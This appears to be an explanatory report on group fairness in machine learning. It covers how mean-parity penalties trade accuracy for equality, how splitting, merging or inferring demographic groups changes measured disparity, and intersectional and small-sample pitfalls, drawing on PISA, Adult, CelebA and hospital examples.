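If the records are right and a model starts from the best predictor, mean parity raises the squared error of every group whose average moves. For the PISA students, the increase would be about 0.006 for the poor group and 0.008 for the wealthy group. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) proposes a "no-harm" rule, under which no group's risk may be higher than it was in the original model. If risk means squared error, mean parity violates that rule here.

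*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) criticises "levelling down", which means achieving equality by making every group worse off or by bringing better-off groups down. In its example, a cancer screening system misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers can flag more Black patients, though this causes some false alarms. They can close any remaining gap by flagging fewer white patients, but this helps no Black patient and leaves more cancers untreated.

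Fairness measures permit this because they require groups to have equal rates but don't set the level. Accepting everyone and accepting no one both satisfy statistical parity. Developers then choose the most accurate model that meets the requirement. This usually raises one group's rate and lowers the other's by changing uncertain decisions. Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rates, such as a hit rate that every group must reach.

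How often fairness methods make every group worse off seems to depend on the task. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a study of computer vision in which most fairness methods lowered the average hit rate of every group. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), adjusting cut-offs to equalise error rates lowered every group's accuracy by a similar amount. But when Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on 44 tasks with tabular data in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose strongly in 38 to 84% of tasks, depending on the method, and the advantaged group's fell strongly in 31 to 63%.

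They also tried applying the best method only to the disadvantaged group. This kept the gains without lowering the other group's selection rate. Compared with applying the method to everyone, overall accuracy was about the same and the overall selection rate was only 0.01 higher on average. But this approach accepts more people than the original model did, so an institution with a fixed number of places can't use it.

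Levelling down also happens outside experiments. To comply with a legal settlement, Meta built a system to reduce differences in who sees its ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced the variance measured under the settlement but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement didn't require the total number of views to stay the same.

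### When a loss may be acceptable

Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses for one group that bring no gain to another. In the screening example, they accept lower accuracy when it means finding more cancers, because a missed cancer does more harm than an unnecessary scan. Competition for a fixed number of places is different, because a place that one applicant loses goes to another.

Whether equality can justify making both groups worse off depends on the algorithm's inputs, as Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024) show in *Algorithm Design*. They define fairness as a small difference between the groups' error rates. Their fairness-accuracy frontier contains every pair of error rates that no other algorithm can improve in both fairness and accuracy.

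Suppose a clinic has less precise records for poor patients than for rich ones. Even the algorithm that works best for poor patients is wrong about 30% of them but only 20% of rich patients. Liang and colleagues call such inputs group-skewed. Starting from this algorithm, the clinic can narrow the gap only by raising both error rates, for example to 32% and 28%. Someone who cares enough about equality could reasonably choose to do so. If each group's best algorithm instead works better for that group than for the other, the inputs are group-balanced, and fairness can never justify raising both error rates. Liang and colleagues examined two healthcare datasets and found one of each kind.

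This defence applies to equal errors, but not to equal average predictions. The clinic could also try to remove the cause of the gap by keeping better records for poor patients.

In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) examine what happens when a designer has to estimate the frontier from limited data. They study a single linear model for two groups whose outcomes are equally noisy, a case that is always group-balanced. The estimated model has more error than the one the designer was aiming for, and the extra error can fall mostly on one group. To reduce this extra error, they recommend collecting more data from a group if its inputs vary more or if the designer gives its errors more weight. If the relationship between inputs and outcomes differs greatly between the groups, and the designer also has to estimate how the inputs vary, they recommend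 sampling the groups more evenly.

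## How the choice of groups changes the penalty and its cost

The minimum increase in squared error from mean parity is the variance of the groups' average outcomes, so it depends on how people are grouped. Redrawing the groups can change this increase even if all outcomes and scores stay the same.

### Splitting and merging groups

By the law of total variance,

variance of outcomes = between-group variance + average variance within groups,

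with both terms on the right weighted by group size. The left side doesn't depend on the groups. In the Australian PISA data it is 0.247, and the differences between the three wealth groups account for 0.0037 of it. Splitting a group moves variance from the last term to the one before it. If a group splits into parts a and b, with population shares pₐ and p_b and average outcomes ȳₐ and ȳ_b, the between-group variance rises by

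[pₐ · p_b / (pₐ + p_b)] · (ȳₐ − ȳ_b)².

This is zero if the two parts have the same average and positive otherwise. Splitting groups therefore can't lower the size-weighted variance, and merging them can't raise it:

| Grouping of the PISA students | Between-group variance |
|---|---|
| Poor 25%, middle 50%, wealthy 25% | 0.0037 |
| Poor and middle merged | 0.0028 |
| Middle and wealthy merged | 0.0020 |
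| Poor and wealthy merged | 0.00005 |
| Three equal thirds with the same three averages | 0.0048 |

The last row changes the groups' sizes, which puts more students far from the overall average. The row is hypothetical because a real bottom third would include students better off than those in the bottom quarter, so its average would probably be higher.

A similar rule holds for any loss and any kind of model. If the average scores are equal across small groups, they are also equal across any larger groups made up of them. Requiring equal averages across the small groups therefore allows the same models or fewer, so with the same inputs, the lowest achievable loss stays the same or rises.

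The unweighted variance doesn't follow this rule. Splitting the middle PISA group at random into two halves with the same average lowers the unweighted variance by a quarter, from 48.5 to 36.5 squared points, although no student's result changes. Splitting a group can't reduce the largest gap, because the group's average lies between the averages of its parts.

Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025), in *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, found the same contrast in a simulation. As they added groups between two fixed extremes, the largest gap in selection rates stayed level, but their preferred measure, the PQ Index, fell. In the version they used, this index equals

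1 − 1/√(1 + unweighted variance / squared mean),

so extra groups near the middle dilute it. On the Adult census data, where they divided people ever more finely by sex, race and age, both measures rose. With about 50 groups, some contained only one of the two outcomes, and the largest gap could become extreme.

### How much a small group counts

The unweighted variance gives every group the same influence, so each member of a small group has more of it. A small increase in one person's score changes the unweighted variance by 2(mₖ − μ)/(K · nₖ) per unit of increase, where nₖ is the size of the person's group. It changes the size-weighted variance by 2(mₖ − m̄)/n per unit, where n is the size of the population. With five groups, and with mₖ equally far from μ and m̄, the score of someone in a 1% group has 20 times as much effect on the unweighted variance as on the size-weighted one.

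Whether the penalty weights groups by size also changes the effect of a given λ. Suppose there are two groups and training can shift each group's scores freely. A size-weighted penalty with λ = 1 halves the gap whatever the groups' sizes. An unweighted penalty with λ = 1 also halves it if the groups are equal, but leaves 4% of it if one group is a 1% minority. The total loss of accuracy is still small, because few people's scores move far. But with an unweighted penalty, a λ chosen on a balanced dataset can be far too strong on an unbalanced one.

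### Wealth, age and skin tone

Wealth, age and skin tone vary continuously, so a penalty on group averages needs somebody to choose cut points. Suppose that wealth is normally distributed and that average test results rise with it in a straight line. Different groupings then capture different shares of the variance in results that is due to wealth:

| Groups | Share captured |
|---|---|
| Poorest 10% and everyone else | 34% |
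| Two halves | 64% |
| Bottom quarter, middle half, top quarter | 81% |
| Four quarters | 86% |
| Every level of wealth separately | 100% |

If this described the PISA students, equalizing average predictions at every level of wealth would reduce accuracy by about 0.0045, compared with 0.0037 for equalizing them across the three groups. The gap depends even more on the cut points. It would be about 11 points between the richer and poorer halves, 17 between the top and bottom quarters, and 23 between the top and bottom tenths.

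Cutting wealth into groups also treats students near a boundary very differently. Equalising the three PISA averages with the least loss of accuracy raises middle students' predicted scores by 0.7 points and lowers wealthy students' by 9.2. Two students with almost the same wealth, on opposite sides of the boundary between those groups, therefore end up 9.9 points further apart. Within each group, the richer students keep their advantage.

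Cut points can also come from the data. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, look for the division with the largest size-weighted between-group variance. With two groups, this means maximising p(1 − p) times the squared gap, where p is one group's share of the population, which discourages singling out a tiny extreme group. Their method, FairGroups, lays a fine grid over the attribute, calculates the rate of positive outcomes for every stretch of the grid, and then tries every combination of cuts. The user must choose the number of groups, because adding groups never lowers this variance.

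In a simulation of 50,000 people with five true levels of disadvantage, FairGroups' groups matched the true levels on 99% of pairs of people, meaning that both groupings put the pair together or both separated it. K-means, a standard clustering method, reached 97%. When people were unevenly spread along the attribute, FairGroups reached 97% and k-means fell to 80%.

Shilova and colleagues then trained a network on 84,602 CelebA photographs of women to predict the label "attractive". They chose this label only as an illustration, and warn that the labelling is known to be biased. The darker a woman's skin, the less often the network predicted the label. The between-group variance in these predictions was 0.078 with the six groups of the Fitzpatrick scale, a common classification of skin tone, and 0.092 with six groups from FairGroups. On a second set of 26,906 photographs, the FairGroups cut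 points from the first set gave a variance of 0.090, close to the 0.093 from cut points fitted to the second set. The same network scored both sets, so this doesn't test whether the groups would suit another model.

They also used each grouping to make the groups' score distributions more alike, and measured how strongly the adjusted scores still depended on skin tone:

| Grouping used for the adjustment | Accuracy | Dependence on skin tone |
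|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 79.3% | 0.126 |
| Fitzpatrick scale | 78.2% | 0.095 |
| K-means | 78.3% | 0.065 |
| FairGroups | 78.1% | 0.039 |

All three adjustments lowered accuracy by about one point, but the one based on FairGroups removed far more of the dependence. The absolute figures are doubtful, however. A yes-or-no prediction has a variance of at most 0.25, so a between-group variance of 0.092 implies a correlation with skin tone of at least 0.6. The table measures dependence as a maximal correlation, which should therefore also start at 0.6 or more, but the table gives 0.126.

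That measure, the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi coefficient, avoids the need for cut points. It is the largest possible correlation between any function of the score and any function of the attribute, and it is zero only if the two are independent. Generalized Disparate Impact is a modified version. If only averages matter, the natural quantity to penalize is the variance of the average score across all levels of the attribute. The variance between groups approaches this value as the groups become finer.

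The ordinary covariance between score and attribute is simpler but detects only straight-line trends. If equal numbers of people are aged 20, 40 and 60, and their average scores are 40, 60 and 40 respectively, the covariance is zero even though the averages differ by up to 20 points. Another objection, from Shilova and colleagues, is that measures of overall dependence don't show who is at a disadvantage, which regulators applying laws such as the EU's AI Act need to know.

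### Sex and race together

Equal averages for each of two attributes don't guarantee equal averages for their combinations. Suppose four groups are equal in size:

| Group | Average outcome | Average score after parity by sex and by race |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 70 | 65 |
| White women | 56 | 55 |
| Black men | 54 | 55 |
| Black women | 60 | 65 |

Before any adjustment, the average prediction is 62 for men and 58 for women, and 63 for white people and 57 for Black people. Parity by sex adds 4 squared points of error and parity by race adds 9, so both together add 13. All four averages are then 60, but white men and Black women still average 10 points more than white women and Black men. Separate penalties for sex and race don't penalize this difference, and removing it adds another 25 squared points.

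The experiments with PSCRF leave this question open, because Zhang and colleagues treated family status and father's education as two separate attributes.

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give the most extreme case, a classifier that accepts all Black men, all white women and nobody else. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race. They call this "fairness gerrymandering", whether or not it is intentional.

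Their remedy is to require approximate parity for a very large collection of subgroups. For statistical parity, every subgroup g in the collection must satisfy

(share of people in g) · |selection rate in g − overall selection rate| ≤ γ.

Weighting by size lets small groups deviate further from the overall rate. If γ is 0.01, a group with half the population may differ by 2 percentage points, a 10% group by 10 points, and a 1% group by any amount. Kearns and colleagues consider an allowance of this kind necessary because nobody can reliably estimate a tiny group's selection rate. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) omits the weighting from their definition, which makes the definition much stricter for small groups.

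Checking many subgroups can be slow. Eighteen yes-or-no attributes define 262,144 combinations, and groups based on numerical attributes are even more numerous. Kearns and colleagues prove that searching for a subgroup that violates the limit γ is equivalent to predicting the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes. Suppose a classifier accepts half of all people and one subgroup violates the limit. Then guessing "accepted" for its members and "rejected" for everyone else, or the reverse, will be right more often than 50% + γ. Conversely, a rule that predicts the decisions well from the protected attributes identifies a subgroup with an unusual selection rate.

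An auditor can therefore train an ordinary model to predict the decisions from the protected attributes alone. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can solve this problem for every dataset, even for subgroups as simple as "Black and female and over 60". Ordinary learning methods often do well in practice, but a violation may still exist when they find none.

Kearns and colleagues train a fair classifier through a game between two algorithms. The Learner minimises errors plus penalties on certain subgroups. The Auditor searches for the subgroup with the worst violation, and the Learner must then take that subgroup into account. Many rounds of this produce a collection of classifiers, and the institution picks one at random for each decision.

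They tested this by predicting which communities in the US crime data had high crime rates. The Learner used 122 inputs, and the Auditor could define a subgroup by any weighted sum of 18 attributes related to race. The criterion was equal false positive rates rather than equal average scores, with each subgroup weighted by its number of communities without high crime. The error rate was about 12% when the permitted unfairness was 0.025 and about 21% when it was zero. Predicting low crime everywhere would have had an error rate of about 30%, so reducing the permitted unfairness from 0.025 to zero halved the model's advantage over that rule. These results come from the training data, and most runs took thousands of rounds to settle.

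According to the survey, Kearns and colleagues later found in experiments that common fairness methods often achieve parity for single attributes but violate it substantially for combinations of attributes.

### Chance differences between small groups

Finer groups also have fewer members, so their averages are less certain. Even if every group has the same true average, the averages in a sample will differ by chance, and any measure of their spread will be above zero. Suppose the variance within each group is s² and a sample of n people contains K groups. The expected size-weighted variance of the sample averages is then

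true variance + (K − 1) · s² / n.

With 1,000 independent answers from PISA students, the second term would be about 0.0005 for three groups, a modest addition to the true value of 0.0037. With 40 groups it would be about 0.0095, so an institution that used such a sample to forecast the loss of accuracy from parity would greatly overestimate it. If the variance is unweighted, a few very small groups can account for most of the excess.

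Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this problem for measures such as accuracy and hit rates, and the same algebra applies to average scores. In simulations, all six measures of spread they examined were too high, including the largest gap. For the unweighted variance with a divisor of K − 1, the excess is the average of the groups' squared standard errors. Suppose 5,000 people are split into 100 equal groups, and a model's true accuracy is 80% in every group. The groups' measured accuracies will still have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points.

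The first correction is to estimate this excess and subtract it. Statisticians have used this estimator since the 1950s, and it is right on average. But it fails with the bootstrap, a common way to calculate margins of error. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the original one and recalculates the result for each. Each new sample contains the chance variation of the original plus more from the redrawing, and the correction removes only one of the two.

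Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both. If a redrawn group of nₖ people has a rate of Y, their "double-corrected" estimator subtracts the average over groups of

2Y(1 − Y)/nₖ − Y(1 − Y)/nₖ².

They checked how often 95% intervals contained the true variance in 1,000 simulations of 100 groups:

| Simulated groups | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
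| Unequal sizes, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal performance | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal performance | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

They then trained a model on the Adult data and compared five racial groups, eight age groups and their 40 combinations. The oldest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data. Without a correction, the model's hit rates appeared to differ significantly by race and by age, but with the double correction, the intervals included zero. This doesn't prove that the hit rates are equal, since a real difference could easily go undetected with so few people in some groups.

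Small training batches inflate this penalty on average, as they do the two-group penalty. For K groups, the size-weighted variance in a batch of B people is too high by an average of (K − 1)s²/B if every group appears in the batch, where s is the standard deviation of scores within each group. If s is 20 points and B is 128, the excess is about 6 squared points for three groups and 122 for 40 groups. By comparison, the true variance for the three PISA groups is 36.5.

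If scores can move freely, the best response to this excess shrinks each score's distance from its group's average to

1 / [1 + λ(K − 1)/B]

of its original size. With λ = 1, this is a shrinkage of under 2% for three groups but about 23% for 40 groups. This squeezing lowers accuracy without narrowing the true gaps.

Besides using larger batches, programmers can subtract an estimate of (K − 1)s²/B from the penalty in each batch. The result will sometimes be negative, and they should leave it that way, because replacing negative values with zero would bring back some of the excess. The double correction isn't needed here unless the batches are bootstrap samples used to calculate a margin of error.

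### Broad racial categories

Institutions often record only broad categories. By the splitting rule, these can understate the true size-weighted variance but never overstate it. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) examined how much broad categories hide at a Boston hospital. The study used about 418,000 emergency visits by 201,000 patients, who could choose a broad category (white, Black, Asian or Hispanic) or a more specific one, such as Chinese or Cape Verdean. This gave 26 narrower groups, counting the people who chose only a given broad category as a separate group.

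The researchers predicted three outcomes: admission to hospital, death or intensive care, and a return visit within 72 hours. For each outcome, they compared groups on four measures of performance. In 9 of the 12 cases, performance varied more between narrow groups within a broad category than between the four broad categories, sometimes more than twice as much. Small group sizes alone would produce some of this extra variation, but the pattern remained when the researchers cut the broad categories down to similar sizes.

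These are differences in performance rather than in average scores, but the outcomes also occurred at different rates in the narrow groups. For example, Brazilian patients, whom the hospital's records class as white, needed admission less often than white patients overall. A penalty that compared only the four broad categories would not specifically push Brazilian patients' average score closer to any other group's.

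The size-weighted variance might not rise much if the penalty used all 26 groups. About 92% of white patients and 83% of Black patients gave only the broad category, so most of the narrower groups are small. Movva and colleagues gave each narrow group equal weight within its category. Their results show that particular communities can be far from the average, but an institution can't infer from those results that parity would reduce overall accuracy much more if the penalty used the narrower groups.

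### Missing and inferred membership

When nobody has recorded people's groups, an institution may estimate them. A common US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses a person's surname and the make-up of their neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they belong to each of six racial and ethnic categories. An analyst can then calculate a group's average score by weighting each person's score by the probability that they belong to it.

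Such averages can be wrong even if the probabilities are right overall. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, show that the error depends on how far off the probabilities are among people with particular outcomes or predictions. Suppose a group makes up 20% of a lender's applicants, and the lender accepts 30% of its members and 55% of everyone else. The group then makes up 12% of the accepted applicants and 28% of the rejected ones. If the estimated probabilities of membership instead average 16% among the accepted and 24% among the rejected, they still average 20% overall, but the group's estimated acceptance rate is 40%, and the estimated gap is 12.5 points instead of 25.

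Errors like this arise when people with the same surname and neighbourhood but different races get different scores. The probabilities are the same for those people, so a penalty based on the probabilities misses that part of the gap. Lin and Booth's earlier experiments with estimated groups had the same weakness.

Wastvedt and colleagues suggest a sensitivity analysis. The analyst chooses a plausible range for the average error in the probabilities among accepted and rejected people, and recalculates the group's rate across that range. In the lending example, an analyst who thinks the probabilities understate the difference by up to four points on each side would report an acceptance rate between 30% and 40%. The width of the range depends on judgement or outside data, because the lender can't measure the errors from its own records.

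Random mistakes in recording people's groups are less harmful. If 10% of people in each of two equal groups have the wrong group label, and the mistakes are unrelated to their scores, the measured gap is 20% smaller than the true gap and the measured between-group variance is 36% smaller than the true variance. An institution would underestimate how much accuracy it would lose by reaching parity, but closing the measured gap would still close the true one.

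### Choosing groups to suit a conclusion

Because there are so many possible groupings, someone can look for one that gives the answer they want. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two people, Alice and Bob, who each search a dataset for attributes by which an algorithm seems biased against their own group, and both find them. An outsider can defend the same algorithm by pointing to groups with no difference. The paper treats this as a form of p-hacking, the practice of running many statistical tests and reporting only the convenient ones.

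The more groups are compared, the more likely it is that a chance difference will look like bias. If a fair model is tested with 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%. Searching for the cut points that give the largest between-group variance, as FairGroups does, carries a similar risk in small samples. Anyone who uses this kind of search should check the chosen groups on new data.

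The choice of groups can also hide a real difference just as easily. In the PISA data, comparing middle students with everyone else gives a gap of only 1.4 points, because the poor and wealthy students' differences from the middle nearly cancel out. Few people would accept that grouping, but merging the middle and wealthy groups seems more reasonable and still hides almost half of the variance.

Choosing the groups before seeing any results protects against both kinds of search. Publishing the size and average of every narrow group large enough to measure also helps, because readers can use these figures to calculate the average of any broader group. They can't calculate the narrow groups' averages from those of broad groups.

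### Which groups are owed parity

Derr and Williamson (2025), in *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning*, argue that no mathematical definition can determine which groups should have equal averages. They start from the probability theory of Richard von Mises, who called a sequence random if certain ways of selecting items from it leave the frequencies unchanged. A coin's results are random in this sense if heads are as common among, say, every third toss as among all tosses.

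If the sequence consists of yes-or-no predictions and the selections are groups of people, randomness is the same condition as statistical parity. Both depend on a list of selections or groups that somebody has to supply. Derr and Williamson conclude that choosing this list is an ethical decision that people can reasonably dispute and that needs reasons from the particular setting. Their proof concerns idealised infinite sequences, but the conclusion doesn't seem to depend on that.

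We still have to choose which groups to compare because, as Derr and Williamson point out, only constant predictions would satisfy parity across every possible group. The splitting rule leads to the same result, because if every person is a group, the between-group variance of the scores is their total variance. Kearns and colleagues make the related point that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies.

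Groups should be chosen for ethical reasons rather than statistical convenience. A school system can measure the model's average prediction precisely for a group that makes up a quarter of its students, but hardly at all for a small refugee community. If it leaves the community out of the penalty for that reason, it should look for another way to check how the model treats those students, such as collecting more data or reviewing individual cases.
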